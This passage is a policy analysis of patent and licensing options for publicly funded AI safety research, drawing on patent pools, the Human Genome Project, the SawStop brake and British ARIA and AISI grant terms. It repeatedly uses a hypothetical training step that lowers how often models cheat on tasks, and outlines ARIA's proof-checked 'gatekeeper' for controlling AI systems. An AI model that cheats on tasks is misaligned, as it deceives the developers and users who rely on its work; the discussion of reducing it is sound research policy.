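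SAIL's model is the Open Invention Network (OIN), which protects Linux, a free operating system, from patent suits. OIN's thousands of members agree not to assert their patents against Linux and related software, and each gets the same protection from the others. Members can also use OIN's patents, which companies such as Philips, Sony and IBM donated or helped to buy. NLnet, a Dutch foundation that funds open technology, has joined OIN and encourages others to join, saying membership is free.

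Open Invention Network (OIN) limits its members' obligation to a published list of software packages, so a company can join without giving up its patents on, say, cameras. But the list needs updating as software changes. Under the *OIN 2.0 License Agreement*, members who signed before January 27, 2026 stay under the older list unless they sign the new agreement, which also covers future expansions. A similar arrangement for AI training methods would probably need to provide for updates from the start, because the methods change quickly.

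OIN's size shows that many companies will accept a reciprocal promise when they all depend on the same technology. It is weaker evidence that the promise prevents lawsuits, since nobody knows how many companies would otherwise have sued over Linux.

### How a licence can force openness

A member of SAIL or OIN shares patents within an agreed field. A patent owner acting alone can use a narrower condition, which requires anyone who improves an invention to share the improvement. This is copyleft applied to a patent. For the university group's training step, it would work as follows:

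1. The university patents the step. It offers a free licence to any developer that agrees to describe its improvements to the other licensees and let them use any patents on those improvements for free.
2. A developer accepts the licence and finds a better version of the step, which it patents.
3. The better version still includes the original step, so the developer can't use it without the university's licence.
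4. If the developer refuses to share, the university can end the licence. The developer would then infringe the university's patent by using its own improvement.
5. If the developer shares, the other licensees can build on the improvement, and they must share what they add.

Under a bare pledge, the university has already promised not to sue, so it has nothing to withdraw at the fourth step. The developer can use the original version for free, patent the better version and refuse to license it to anyone.

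A defensive pledge like OpenAI's doesn't solve this problem, because it lets the owner of the original patent retaliate only against companies that act against the owner, and this developer would be suing its competitors. The university could add a term that withdraws its promise from anyone who sues another user of the step. This would protect other users from lawsuits, but it wouldn't make the developer disclose an improvement it kept secret.

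The effect on safety depends on how many developers accept the reciprocal terms. Suppose again that there are ten developers, that their models cheat on 20% of tasks, and that the step cuts this to 10%. One developer then finds an improvement that cuts the rate to 5%. Developers without a licence obey the patent, so their models still cheat on 20% of tasks.

| Terms for the original step | Who can use the improvement | Average cheating rate |
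|---|---|---|
| Bare pledge | The developer that found it | 9.5% |
| Licence for five members of a pool, including that developer | The five members | 12.5% |
| Reciprocal licence, all ten accept | All ten | 5% |
| Reciprocal licence, three refuse | The seven that accept | 9.5% |

With these numbers, the university should choose the reciprocal licence if it expects no more than two developers to refuse. If three refuse, the licence does no better than a bare pledge, and if four refuse, it does worse.

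The table also assumes that the licence terms don't affect whether someone finds the improvement. But a developer that must share its improvements has less reason to look for them. It also has a reason to hide any it finds, and the university would struggle to detect this. The reciprocal licence is therefore likely to work best for techniques that developers use in the open, such as published safety tests.

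### The Eco-Patent Commons

The Eco-Patent Commons is the best-studied test of whether pledging patents for free use spreads the inventions they cover. IBM, Nokia, Pitney Bowes and Sony started it in January 2008 with the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a business association. Companies listed patents on environmentally useful inventions and promised not to enforce them. Anyone could use a listed invention without joining the commons, paying a fee or telling the owner.

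The economists Bronwyn Hall and Christian Helmers studied 238 of the pledged patents in *Innovation and diffusion of clean/green technology* (2013). To check whether the companies had given away only patents they didn't want, Hall and Helmers compared the pledged patents with others from the same companies, and with patents on similar technologies from other owners. The pledged patents seemed about as valuable as the average patent in their owners' portfolios, but less valuable than others in the same technologies.

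Hall and Helmers then used citations in later patents to measure whether the inventions had spread. If the pledges had encouraged other inventors to build on them, the pledged patents should have gained citations relative to similar patents, but they found no discernible effect.

The study covered only the first few years of the commons, and citations don't capture use by a company that patents nothing itself, such as a factory that adopts a cleaner way of washing its equipment. After the commons closed in 2016, Contreras, Hall and Helmers (2019) examined its longer record in *Pledging Patents for the Public Good* and again found no sign that it had helped the inventions spread. The companies also had little evidence of use, because users didn't have to register.

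One likely explanation is that something other than patents had kept people from using the inventions. A company might not have known about an invention, or might have needed the inventor's help to make it work. AI developers might likewise ignore a safety technique because it slows down their products or because they can't reproduce the result, and a promise not to sue wouldn't remove either obstacle. The university group's step at least saves developers money, though they might still need its code and know-how.

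The comparison is limited because green technology often requires new equipment, while an AI developer can try a training method in software. The study also tested a free pledge, not a reciprocal licence.

### Could a public funder contribute patents?

A US agency could license its own patents on reciprocal terms, including patents on its employees' inventions. It couldn't contribute its government-use licence to a university's invention, because that licence is non-transferable. For the training step, it would have to make reciprocal licensing a condition of the funding, either by determining that exceptional circumstances apply or by using an "other transaction" agreement. Funders can attach patent promises to research money, as Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency does in an AI safety programme.

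Medicine has a precedent for a public body sharing its patents. In 2010 the National Institutes of Health became the first patent holder to license patents to the Medicines Patent Pool, which helps manufacturers supply cheaper medicines to poorer countries. The patents related to the HIV drug darunavir. Manufacturers also needed patents held by Johnson & Johnson, which declined to license them to the pool. An agency that shared the training step could face the same problem if developers also needed the university's older scoring method.

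A reciprocal licence could give the public access to later improvements and some protection against lawsuits. The university could withdraw its licence from a developer that sued other users for infringing its own patents. Simply publishing the step would provide neither benefit, though it would stop others from patenting the same step.

In exchange, the funder would have to pay for the patent and defend it against the kind of eligibility challenges that have defeated other machine-learning patents. Some developers would also delay using the step while their lawyers studied the terms. The licence may be worth this expense and delay for a technique that many companies will probably build on. Publication is clearly better if nobody is likely to improve the technique, because the funder would be paying for a right to improvements that will probably never be made.

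Joining SAIL would be a poor substitute for either. If the university contributed the step to SAIL and licensed it to nobody else, OpenAI and Google would have no permission to use it. The university could solve this by also licensing the step to outsiders for free, but they would then have less reason to join and share their own patents.

### Antitrust and exclusion

Competitors that share patents can break antitrust law, although sharing often benefits the public. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission accept in their *Antitrust Guidelines for the Licensing of Intellectual Property* (2017) that sharing patents can lower costs and avoid expensive lawsuits. They worry more when the companies sharing patents together have market power and exclude others that can't compete effectively without the shared technology.

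SAIL's present terms don't look especially threatening on this test. OpenAI and Google are strong competitors without it, and the fee is tiny compared with the cost of developing a foundation model. The danger would grow if nearly every large developer joined and then made it hard for newcomers to join. In *SAIL Foundation*, Marks & Clerk expects questions about whether members must license on fair and non-discriminatory terms, as owners of patents essential to mobile-phone standards often must.

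Those questions would become more urgent if a safety standard required a patented technique. CMS notes that the European bodies writing standards under the EU's AI Act have intellectual property rules that could lead to standard-essential patents. A developer that couldn't get a licence on reasonable terms would then struggle to comply. A public funder could prevent this by committing in advance to license every developer on the same terms.

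The American guidelines also warn that members may do less research if they must share future inventions at little cost, because each can wait for the others to do the work. Reciprocal licences raise the same concern, which a university can reduce by asking developers to share only their patents on improvements to the step itself.

Linda Biel, who manages SAIL, told Scherer that it had not ruled out Chinese members but did not want to admit companies with a history of ignoring intellectual property rights. Yehua Zhang, a technology lawyer who practises in China, has urged the Chinese government to set up its own pool modelled on SAIL. With two separate pools, developers in each country could lack permission to use the other's patented safety techniques. An American agency worried about capability spillover might welcome this, but it would gain no control over published techniques that had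 no patent in China.

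## Leaving an invention unpatented: the Human Genome Project and the table-saw brake

A funder that doesn't want to run a licensing scheme can publish a technique and let everyone use it. The Human Genome Project, the international effort that sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, did this on a large scale. SawStop, an American toolmaker, instead patented its brake that stops table saws from cutting off fingers, and those patents became one of the main arguments against making such brakes compulsory.

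### The Bermuda Principles

In February 1996 two biologists, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, brought the project's scientists together in Bermuda to agree on how to share their data. yourgenome's *How did the Human Genome Project make science more accessible?* reports that they decided to put all the human DNA sequence the project produced into the public domain, with laboratories releasing each piece within 24 hours of completing it. Laboratories would also tell an international scientists' association what they planned to sequence.

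*Bermuda's Legacy* notes that scientists at the time usually shared their data only after publishing a paper on it. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea of daily release to researchers studying a tiny worm. Sharing data every day helped them check its quality and coordinate their work. By early 1998, the genome project had written daily release into formal policies.

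The funders could insist on daily release because they gave very large grants to only a few laboratories. A chapter published by the National Academies describes daily release as what the laboratories gave in return. The main funders were the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy in the United States, and the Wellcome Trust, a private foundation, in Britain.

Daily release also discouraged patents, because nobody can patent a sequence that is already public. But a laboratory could have applied for a patent just before releasing its data. The American genome institute therefore told its grantees in 1996 that raw sequence with no known function was not suitable for patenting. The Bayh-Dole Act prevented the institute from simply banning such patents, so it warned that it might declare exceptional circumstances if grantees tried to patent large blocks of sequence. It never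 made the declaration.

Companies could still patent what they learned from the free data. A later project, HapMap, which mapped common genetic differences between people, tried to prevent this with a licence that users had to accept online. KEI (2025), the campaign group behind the first Xtandi petition, quotes the project's own history, which says the licence was meant to stop "parasitic patents". Such patents would combine HapMap's data with a little private data and restrict other users. HapMap later dropped the licence.

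### Celera's genes

Celera, a private company, raced the public project to sequence the genome. It sold access to its data and used contracts to stop customers from passing the data on. The economist Heidi Williams used the race to measure how such restrictions affect later research.

When Celera sequenced a gene first, its restrictions on that gene lasted until the public project sequenced it too, which took up to two years. Williams compared these genes with others that had looked similar beforehand but that the public project had sequenced over the same period. She counted the scientific papers and diagnostic tests that each gene had led to by 2009. She also followed individual genes to see whether research on them increased once Celera's restrictions ended.

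Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found that the restrictions had reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%. The gap persisted after the data became free. Two years of restricted access had apparently led researchers to work on other genes, and many of them kept working on those.

Williams compared what happened with what would have happened if the genes Celera sequenced had always been public. She did not show that the public would have been better off without Celera, because the competition may have sped up the public project.

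### Patented genes

Williams and Bhaven Sampat later asked, in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), whether patents on genes had a similar effect. They found that patented genes already looked more valuable before anybody patented them, so they would probably have attracted more research anyway. A simple comparison of patented and unpatented genes would therefore have been misleading.

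They dealt with this in two ways. First, they compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in applications that the Patent Office had rejected. Second, they used the fact that some examiners are more lenient than others. If an applicant's chance of getting a patent depends partly on which examiner handles the application, researchers can treat that part of the outcome almost like a lottery. Both methods suggested that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later scientific research or commercial investment.

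Digitopoly's *Do patents stifle cumulative innovation?* (2014), which discussed an early version of this work, suggested that previous studies had found larger effects because they measured intermediate steps, such as citations. That is a fair point about some of those studies, but Williams also counted diagnostic tests, which are products.

Disclosure is a more likely explanation. The Patent Office publishes most applications whether or not it grants them, so researchers could read about the genes in both of the groups that Sampat and Williams compared. Their comparison measured only the effect of the exclusive right. Celera restricted access to the information, and scientists had to accept its terms before starting work. The two results are compatible if restricting access to information does more harm than patenting something that everyone can read about.

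Neither result applies directly to AI. Gene patents may have done little harm because academics often ignored them, but a large AI company with lawyers might not ignore patents on safety techniques. The Supreme Court also ended US patents on naturally occurring DNA in 2013.

### Defensive publication

Defensive publication stops later patents on a method only if the public document describes every part of the method in enough detail for a skilled person to carry it out. The document also needs a reliable date, which a paper on a public archive has.

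Suppose the university group posts a paper that fully describes its training step. The table shows how the paper would affect other people's patent applications in the United States.

| Someone else's application | Does the paper block it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The same step | Yes | The paper describes all of it |
| Any method that reduces cheating by penalising it during training | Yes, if the group's step does this | One published example is enough to show that a broad claim isn't new |
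| The same step on newer chips | Probably | The change is obvious |
| The step plus a surprising new way of detecting cheating | No | The combination is new and not obvious |
| The same step, in an application filed before the paper appeared | No | The application came first, even if nobody could read it yet |

The main weakness of defensive publication, shown in the fourth row, is that a developer can patent an improvement and refuse to share it, and the group has no patent to license in exchange for access.

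The group can leave competitors fewer improvements to patent by publishing variations alongside its best version, such as other ways of detecting cheating and other sizes of penalty. If the group announced in a blog post that it had penalised cheating but didn't explain how, the post wouldn't stop a company from patenting the particular operations.

An examiner may also miss the paper and grant a patent by mistake. Anyone can send the Patent Office a relevant publication early in an examination, or challenge the patent after it issues, but both take time and a challenge can be expensive. A university that chooses to publish because it is cheap may not want to pay for a challenge.

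### The table-saw brake

A table saw's spinning blade sticks up through a flat surface, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. SawStop's brake runs a small electrical signal through the blade. Skin conducts electricity better than dry wood, so a touch changes the signal, and the saw jams a block into the blade. The blade stops within milliseconds and drops below the table. The user usually gets only a small cut, but has to buy a new brake cartridge and often a new blade.

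In *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that table-saw blades caused 49,176 injuries needing medical treatment in 2017, including about 4,500 amputations. It put the total cost at $3.97 billion, including pain and suffering. According to SawStop's data, its brake had activated more than 7,000 times without a severe injury.

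Stephen Gass, a patent attorney, and his partners first tried to license the invention. Hackaday (2017) reports that Ryobi nearly signed a licence in 2002. It would have paid 3% of the wholesale price of each saw with the brake, rising to 8% if the industry adopted the system. Ryobi never signed, and no other tool company took a licence, so the inventors started building saws themselves.

In April 2003 they also asked the CPSC to require such brakes on all table saws. The agency voted to grant the petition in 2006 but didn't formally start work on a rule until 2011. It proposed one in 2017 and a revised version in 2023. Under the proposed rule, a saw could cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe, standing in for a finger, that moved into the blade at one metre per second.

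The CPSC expected the rule to produce net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. Those totals seem slightly too high, because the agency assumed that brakes would prevent 90% of the cost of injuries, but its final table uses the benefits of preventing 100%. Correcting this gives about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion.

The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* cites an outside review that found a net loss of $388 million a year. The institute represents SawStop's competitors, but it had some evidence. A CPSC study of injuries in 2017 found that saws with newer blade guards, which are much cheaper than brakes, had about one-seventh the injury risk of other saws. But hospital data showed no fall in injuries from 2010 to 2021, as those guards became common. The CPSC gave more weight to the longer hospital record, partly because many users take the guards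 off.

### The monopoly objection

Many critics liked the brake but objected to a law that would force every manufacturer to deal with SawStop. By 2016 Gass had more than 100 patents on the technology. Peter Feldman, the only commissioner to vote against the 2023 proposal, wrote in a statement in the CPSC minutes that the agency might create a monopoly because "it shrugged its shoulders at the possibility".

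The CPSC replied that its rule set a performance target and allowed any technology that met it. It added that two other companies, Bosch and Felder, had developed their own systems, and that manufacturers would have three years to comply. This was a weak answer, because Bosch had already left the market and Felder offered its system only on a saw that cost more than $25,000, while the cheapest table saws cost under $150. SawStop had complained about Bosch to the US trade commission, which barred imports of Bosch's saw in 2017 for infringing two patents.

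The CPSC also had no power to license patents or control prices. As is normal in this kind of analysis, it treated royalties as money passing from one party to another and didn't count them as a cost of the rule, but a buyer still has to pay them. The agency expected higher prices to reduce table-saw sales by 17% to 50%, and some people who didn't buy a new saw would keep an old one without a brake.

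In October 2023 Feldman asked SawStop to commit to licensing on fair terms. Feldman (2023) noted in *COPF Letter to TTS and SawStop* that SawStop's German owner, TTS, had refused in 2019 to work out a licence until a rule looked likely. According to the Power Tool Institute, the company answered that it didn't know whether any of its patents were essential to the rule.

On February 28, 2024, SawStop (2024) offered to give the public one patent, number 9,724,840, on the day a rule requiring brakes like its own took effect. This was a real concession, because opponents had called the patent their main obstacle, but a limited one. The patent expires in 2033, and the three-year compliance period meant that the rule could hardly take effect before 2027, so SawStop would have given up about six years of protection in return for the rule.

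Eleven weeks later, SawStop sued Felder over three other patents. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) said the lawsuit proved that SawStop was a gatekeeper, which its chief executive had denied at a hearing in February. The two companies settled in July, according to Patsnap's *SawStop vs. Felder KG*.

Two members of the House introduced a bill in April 2024 to delay any rule until five years after SawStop's patents expired or became open to other manufacturers, according to ENR's *Safety Commission Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Rule*. One of them, Jeff Duncan, argued in a press release from the Office of Rep. Gluesenkamp Perez that the agency "cannot force the market to adopt a technology that is under patent".

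The CPSC, by then led by Feldman as acting chairman, abandoned the rule in August 2025. The agency's announcement quotes his objection to rules that give "unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". The formal withdrawal, published in the Federal Register (2025) on September 29, says that any future attempt will need a new proposal. The United States still has no federal requirement for these brakes, 23 years after the petition. Woodworking Network reports that the National Consumers League objected to the rollback and said table saws cause about 4,000 amputations a year.

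Patents were only one reason the rule failed. The agency's new leadership dropped several other safety rules at the same time, and the brake would have more than doubled the price of the cheapest saws. But the patents gave opponents an argument that even people who wanted safer saws could accept.

### The patent as a reward

SawStop's early history is a good argument for patenting safety devices. The big manufacturers had the money to develop a brake but didn't sell one. They had a reason to avoid it, since a brake on one model could make their other saws look defective in court. The inventors left their jobs and took the risk themselves. Without patents, a larger company could have waited until SawStop had shown that people would pay for the brake, then copied it and sold it through far more shops. Facing that risk, the inventors might reasonably have decided not to start.

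This is the traditional case for patents, and it is hard to test. *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?* (Williams, 2017) reviews the research and finds very little reliable evidence on whether stronger patents lead to more research. The saw brake is only one example, and the same patents also kept a good device, Bosch's saw, off the market. In CPSC tests, Bosch's saw cut the probe by 1.8 to 2.5 millimetres, compared with 1.5 to 2.8 for SawStop's. Bosch's system left the blade intact, and its cartridge could be used twice.

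The argument for patents as a reward for financial risk is much weaker when the public has already paid for the research. Gass and his partners could have lost their own money, but a university group on a federal grant mostly risks the government's. If the university then sells exclusive rights, the public pays once through taxes and again through higher prices. The genome laboratories sequenced human DNA without exclusive rights because they had grants and wanted scientific credit.

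Part of the argument for patenting still holds if someone has to spend heavily to turn a result into a product. Gass said that SawStop spent about $200,000 on tooling for its first large saw and $700,000 for its first small one, while the industry put the cost of redesigning and retooling at $2 million to $10 million per manufacturer. A publicly funded brake might have needed a patent to persuade a company to spend that much. The training step probably doesn't need one, because the saving on training already gives developers a reason to use it.

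### Publishing the training step

The Celera study is most relevant to the group's examples of cheating. If the university patents the method but lets other researchers see the examples only under a restrictive contract, the contract could discourage those researchers much as Celera's did. Patenting the step and releasing everything else might do less harm. The genome funders' approach goes further, because the agency would make releasing the method, code and data a condition of the grant.

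Suppose again that ten developers have models that cheat on 20% of tasks, and that the step halves that rate. If the university gives one of them an exclusive licence and the others obey the patent, the average rate falls only to 19%. If the group publishes the step and all ten adopt it to save money, the rate falls to 10%.

The saw brake made each saw more expensive, so free use of the patents might not have been enough to persuade manufacturers to fit it. A safety technique that made training more expensive could have the same problem. The government might then need to require the technique, and if one company held the patent, that would become an argument against the rule. A rule that set a limit on cheating, instead of requiring a particular technique, would avoid this objection only if developers had another practical way to meet the limit.

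The CPSC asked for a licensing promise 20 years after the petition, when it had little to offer in return. An agency that funds a technique can ask before it pays, and it should ask for more than SawStop offered. The promise should cover every patent the university owns that developers would need, including the one on its older scoring method, and it should bind anyone who buys those patents. TTS acquired SawStop in 2017, and two years later TTS's chief executive for North America said it was no longer simple to say what a licence should include.

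Publication also gives everyone the capability spillover, a problem that the genome funders mostly didn't face. Cook-Deegan (2017) explains that genome researchers have since had to limit daily release in some projects, partly because the data now often come from identifiable people. Some of the group's examples might contain users' private conversations, which it would have to remove. A 24-hour deadline would also leave the agency almost no time to notice that a step meant to reduce cheating makes training cheaper.

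## Two British programmes and their terms: Safeguarded AI and the Alignment Project

A funder can also sort research by risk before the work begins, publishing some of it and keeping the rest secret. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) planned to do this in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme it launched in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project instead has one standard agreement for all the research its parent department funds.

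Both programmes rely on contracts because Britain has no equivalent of the Bayh-Dole Act. Under the Patents Act 1977, an invention that an employee makes in the course of their normal duties generally belongs to the employer. A British university would therefore own the training step without needing a signed assignment like the one disputed in Stanford v. Roche, unless the inventor was a student it didn't employ. The terms of the grant determine what the public gets in return for its funding.

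### The gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, thought that the usual ways of testing AI models gave too little assurance. A test can reveal a danger, but if it finds none, a user might still trigger one with a question the testers never tried. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system do a particular job only after a proof that it was safe enough. It would work roughly like this:

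1. Experts, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, such as an electricity grid.
2. They set a limit on harm. In one of Dalrymple's examples, there must be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI harms somebody who would have been fine if it had done nothing.
3. A powerful AI trains a controller for the grid and searches for a proof that the controller stays within the limit.
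4. A simple program checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the operators can use the controller.

The checker applies the same rules to every proof, so people don't have to trust the AI that finds one. They still have to trust that the model of the grid is accurate, because a valid proof about an inaccurate model may be of little use.

### Open terms for the shared tools

The programme's shared tools include the language for writing these models and the program that checks the proofs. Dalrymple wanted researchers to build them in public, with open-source code and free access to papers. Researchers could patent an invention only if they also made a patent non-aggression pledge.

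His first reason was that openness would speed up adoption and the flow of ideas. His second was that he hoped countries and companies would eventually use the tools to check each other's AI systems against international rules, which would be more complicated if many parties held private rights to the tools. The second reason is specific to safety, and it is a good one, because a Chinese developer is unlikely to rely on a proof checker if an American competitor could sue it for doing so.

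ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) call for teams to build the tools, published that February and worth £14.2 million, turned the plan into three requirements:

- *Software.* Users can choose between two permissive licences, MIT and Apache 2.
- *Other material.* Anyone can reuse it if they credit the author.
- *Patents.* The owner must make a non-aggression pledge.

ARIA offered two software licences so that people could combine the code with as many other programs as possible. The pledge covers what those licences leave out. The MIT licence, unlike the Apache licence, doesn't expressly include permission to use the contributors' patents on the code, and neither licence covers a company that writes its own program for the same method.

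None of these terms is copyleft, so a company can build a closed product on the tools, or patent an improvement and refuse to share it. ARIA also linked to an example pledge but did not prescribe the wording in the call, so a pledge with conditions as loose as OpenAI's might qualify.

### Secrecy for the machine-learning organisation

ARIA wanted one organisation to develop the AI that would write the models, train the controllers and find the proofs. Dalrymple planned nearly the opposite rules for it. Its staff would work in a secure environment, under strict confidentiality agreements, to prevent leaks of model weights and of most concrete ideas for algorithms. The organisation could file patents without a pledge, but he expected trade secrets to suit most of its inventions better.

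His reason was that the work, if it succeeded, would reduce accidents but also make AI much easier to misuse, so the results should not spread irreversibly. A method for making AI reliably meet any specification would presumably also work for a malicious one. Patent applications would have made such methods public.

ARIA's *TA2*, an early request for expressions of interest, repeated the preference for trade secrets and announced a single grant of £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget. But ARIA also planned to encourage the organisation that received the grant to share information with foreign counterparts, particularly where their systems had to work safely together.

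The preference for trade secrets was gone by April 2025. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) call that month offered £1 million to as many as five teams to plan the organisation, and said there would be no fixed rules on intellectual property. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) call for the full award, in June, confirmed this and let applicants use ARIA's standard terms or argue for different ones. Applicants had to explain how they would choose between patents and trade secrets, when they would release an invention in the public interest, and how they would prevent a restructuring or an exclusive licence from moving the organisation's rights elsewhere.

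ARIA relied on the organisation's structure instead. It excluded for-profit companies, and universities that wanted to run the work directly, because it didn't expect them to meet its standards for governance and security. The host had to be a non-profit with a board whose sole mission was to make sure decisions about releasing technology served humanity. This is a sensible way to handle inventions that don't exist yet, since nobody can say in advance which will be dangerous. But it depends heavily on the board's judgment, and the board couldn't undo the publication of something harmful.

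The university group's training step would have been hard to place in Dalrymple's original scheme. It makes AI do what its developers intend, so it belongs with the work the scheme kept secret, but it would do the most good if every developer used it.

### The change of course

ARIA never awarded the £18 million. Applications closed on October 1, 2025, and ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced a new direction on November 28. Frontier AI had improved so quickly that ARIA no longer thought it worth developing specialised AI to use the tools, and preferred to make the tools more powerful. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page now lists the machine-learning part of the programme as cancelled.

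Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, confirms in the revised plan from May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million moved to the tools. She adds that an international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page gives another reason for the move to cybersecurity: events had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. This also weakens the argument for secrecy, because hiding one organisation's methods achieves less when people can misuse powerful models from elsewhere. However, ARIA did not give this as a reason to abandon trade secrets, and the planned organisation was cancelled before it opened, so its cancellation isn't evidence that secrecy fails.

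The cancellation also left the open tools without a planned long-term maintainer. Under the June 2025 call, the machine-learning organisation would have taken over maintenance of their code in late 2027. An open licence allows anyone to maintain the code but provides no funding for the work. Ammann now lists maintenance among the questions she is still trying to answer.

### Terms for the cybersecurity projects

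The programme now pays teams to write security-critical software and, with AI's help, prove that it has certain properties. Such proofs used to be very slow to produce; according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for proposals, one earlier team needed about 27 person-years to verify 9,300 lines of an operating system's core. In the new projects, teams build and verify for six weeks, a separate group attacks the result for a week, and the teams then review what happened for a week.

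A team owns the software it builds, but it must publish its specifications and proofs. ARIA argues that people can trust verified software only if outsiders can inspect the claims and the evidence. Suppose a team writes a program that controls which devices can join a company's private network. It can sell the program, but it must publish the exact claim that only authorised devices can join, along with the proof.

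That may not be enough for a customer, because a proof applies only to one particular program. Someone who has the proof but not the code can't easily tell whether the product on sale is the program the team verified. Ammann recognises this and suggests that cryptography might eventually let outsiders check a proof without seeing confidential material.

British law has no general grace period like the American one, so a team that publishes a specification revealing its invention before filing for a patent could lose the chance to get one.

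If a team has taken no steps to commercialise or deploy its software within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may give the commercial rights to someone else or require an open licence. This is a small march-in power written into a contract, and it should be much easier to use than the American version because it has one condition and a fixed date. It also partly reverses the agency's position in ARIA (2024), which explained that ARIA would not own the results of its projects or have automatic rights to step in because it thought such rights put companies off.

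However, the condition isn't hard to avoid. Giving one company an exclusive licence would be a step towards commercialisation, even if that company refused to share the software with anyone.

Under ARIA's general approach in 2024, a foreign company that commercialised the results, even by buying the British owner, would also have to pay the UK a fee and give the British government appropriate access to the product. An American AI company that bought the rights to the training step on those terms could withhold it from competitors, but not entirely from the British government, which had paid for it.

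### Clause 17 of the Alignment Project's agreement

The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. DSIT's *The Alignment Project* is the sample agreement for grants the department pays for.

Under clause 17, the recipient owns the results, and the department gets a free, irrevocable, worldwide licence to use them "for the purpose of supporting other projects". The department can reproduce and publish the results and sell products that contain them. It can also pass its rights on to others, which the US government can't do with its licence to federally funded inventions.

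The licence also covers more than patents, because it applies to "IPR Material", which includes databases, know-how, systems and processes. If a British university developed the training step with one of these grants, the department could use the code, the examples of cheating and the notes on which settings worked, as well as the method. The clause doesn't require the university to hand these over, but the department could list them in the agreement's schedule of deliverables, which is tied to payments.

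The agreement does not explain what "supporting other projects" means. On a narrow reading, the department could pass the training step only to other publicly supported research. On a broad reading, the phrase also covers an AI company's next model, and the department could offer the step to every developer for free. The definition of "use" favours the broad reading because it includes sales of products "for use by any person", but that reading would leave the limit on purpose with very little effect.

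The difference matters because a developer that paid the university for an exclusive licence could later find that the department had given the same step to the developer's competitors. A careful buyer would offer less for the licence or ask the department to settle the meaning first.

The definition of IPR Material is also surprisingly wide. It covers everything the recipient produces during the funding period, whether or not the grant paid for it. Read literally, this would give the department a licence to a university's unrelated work in chemistry. Another part of the clause leaves ownership of unrelated work unchanged but does not clearly exclude that work from the licence. This is probably a drafting mistake, and the sample still contains a note in which an official asks whether to change a different clause. A university should ask for a correction before signing.

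Rights that existed before the grant stay with their owner, and the department gets no licence to them unless they fall within that wide definition. If the training step needed the university's older scoring method, the department would have to negotiate for it separately.

The agreement leaves the university free to patent the step, publish it or keep it secret. The university can spend grant money on publishing results but doesn't have to publish anything. The confidentiality clause protects the department's information, so it shouldn't prevent the university from posting a paper about its own results. The department may also publish the results. If it did so before the university filed a patent application, the university could lose the chance to get a British patent, so the two should agree on timing.

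If the takeover of a recipient raises national security concerns, the department can stop paying and demand its money back, but it can't demand ownership of the results.

### The other funders

These terms apply only to projects the department funds. DSIT warns applicants that its partners may use separate agreements with different conditions. The coalition behind the project includes Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Canadian research bodies and ARIA, but no other member's agreement for the project appears to be public. ARIA's general approach roughly indicates what it might ask for.

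The differences could later make it harder for a developer to combine techniques paid for by separate grants. For example, a developer might need one technique to detect cheating and another to penalise it. The department could perhaps license the first directly, but the second might belong to a university that had promised it to a company. A common minimum term, such as free use for safety research, would have reduced this risk without requiring every funder to use the same contract.

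### Crown use

Under section 55 of the Patents Act 1977, any British government department, or anyone it authorises in writing, can use a patented invention "for the services of the Crown" without the owner's permission. The department can authorise the use after it has started. It normally has to tell the patent's owner and pay, and a court sets the terms if the two sides can't agree. The department could therefore use the university's older scoring method if negotiations failed. ARIA is a separate public body and would probably need a department to authorise it.

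British judges have taken a fairly broad view of what counts as a service of the Crown. In Pfizer v. Ministry of Health (1965), decided under an earlier law with the same phrase, the House of Lords held that the phrase covered drugs that National Health Service hospitals gave their patients. The American trial judge in the Moderna case decided nearly the opposite about vaccine doses for the public. A public hospital that used the patented step to train a model for diagnosing its patients would have a good argument in Britain if it had the written authorisation.

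That authorisation can be harder to establish. In IPCom v. Vodafone (2021), Vodafone argued that giving emergency workers priority on its phone network under a government scheme was Crown use of IPCom's patent. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the government had not expressly authorised Vodafone to use the patent and Vodafone could have done what the government wanted without infringing it.

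If a British regulator told developers to halve their models' rate of cheating, a developer that chose the patented step would probably have the same problem. A written order from a department to use that particular step would solve it, but a court would still have to decide whether a company training its own commercial model was serving the Crown.

### Secrecy directions

Britain's counterpart to the American secrecy order is a direction under section 22 of the Patents Act. The comptroller, the official in charge of the patent office, can forbid the publication of information in a patent application on either of two grounds:

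- *National security.* The information is of a type that the government has listed because publishing it might harm national security.
- *Public safety.* Publication might be "prejudicial to the safety of the public".

The American Act has no public-safety ground. This could matter for AI because a test that explains how a model might help someone make a poison could endanger the public without having any military use. The public-safety case against the training step is much weaker, because its risk comes from making AI development cheaper, and a minister would have to argue that this indirect effect was a danger to the public.

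A direction on public-safety grounds can initially last until three months after the usual 18-month publication date. For an application filed on March 1, 2027, with no earlier filing to count from, that means December 1, 2028. The responsible minister can extend the direction after deciding that publication would be harmful, but must then reconsider within nine months of the filing date and at least once every 12 months after that.

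Anyone who breaks a direction can be imprisoned for up to two years. The minister may choose to compensate an inventor who suffers hardship, but only if the Treasury agrees. American inventors have a stronger right to compensation on paper, because they can sue for it.

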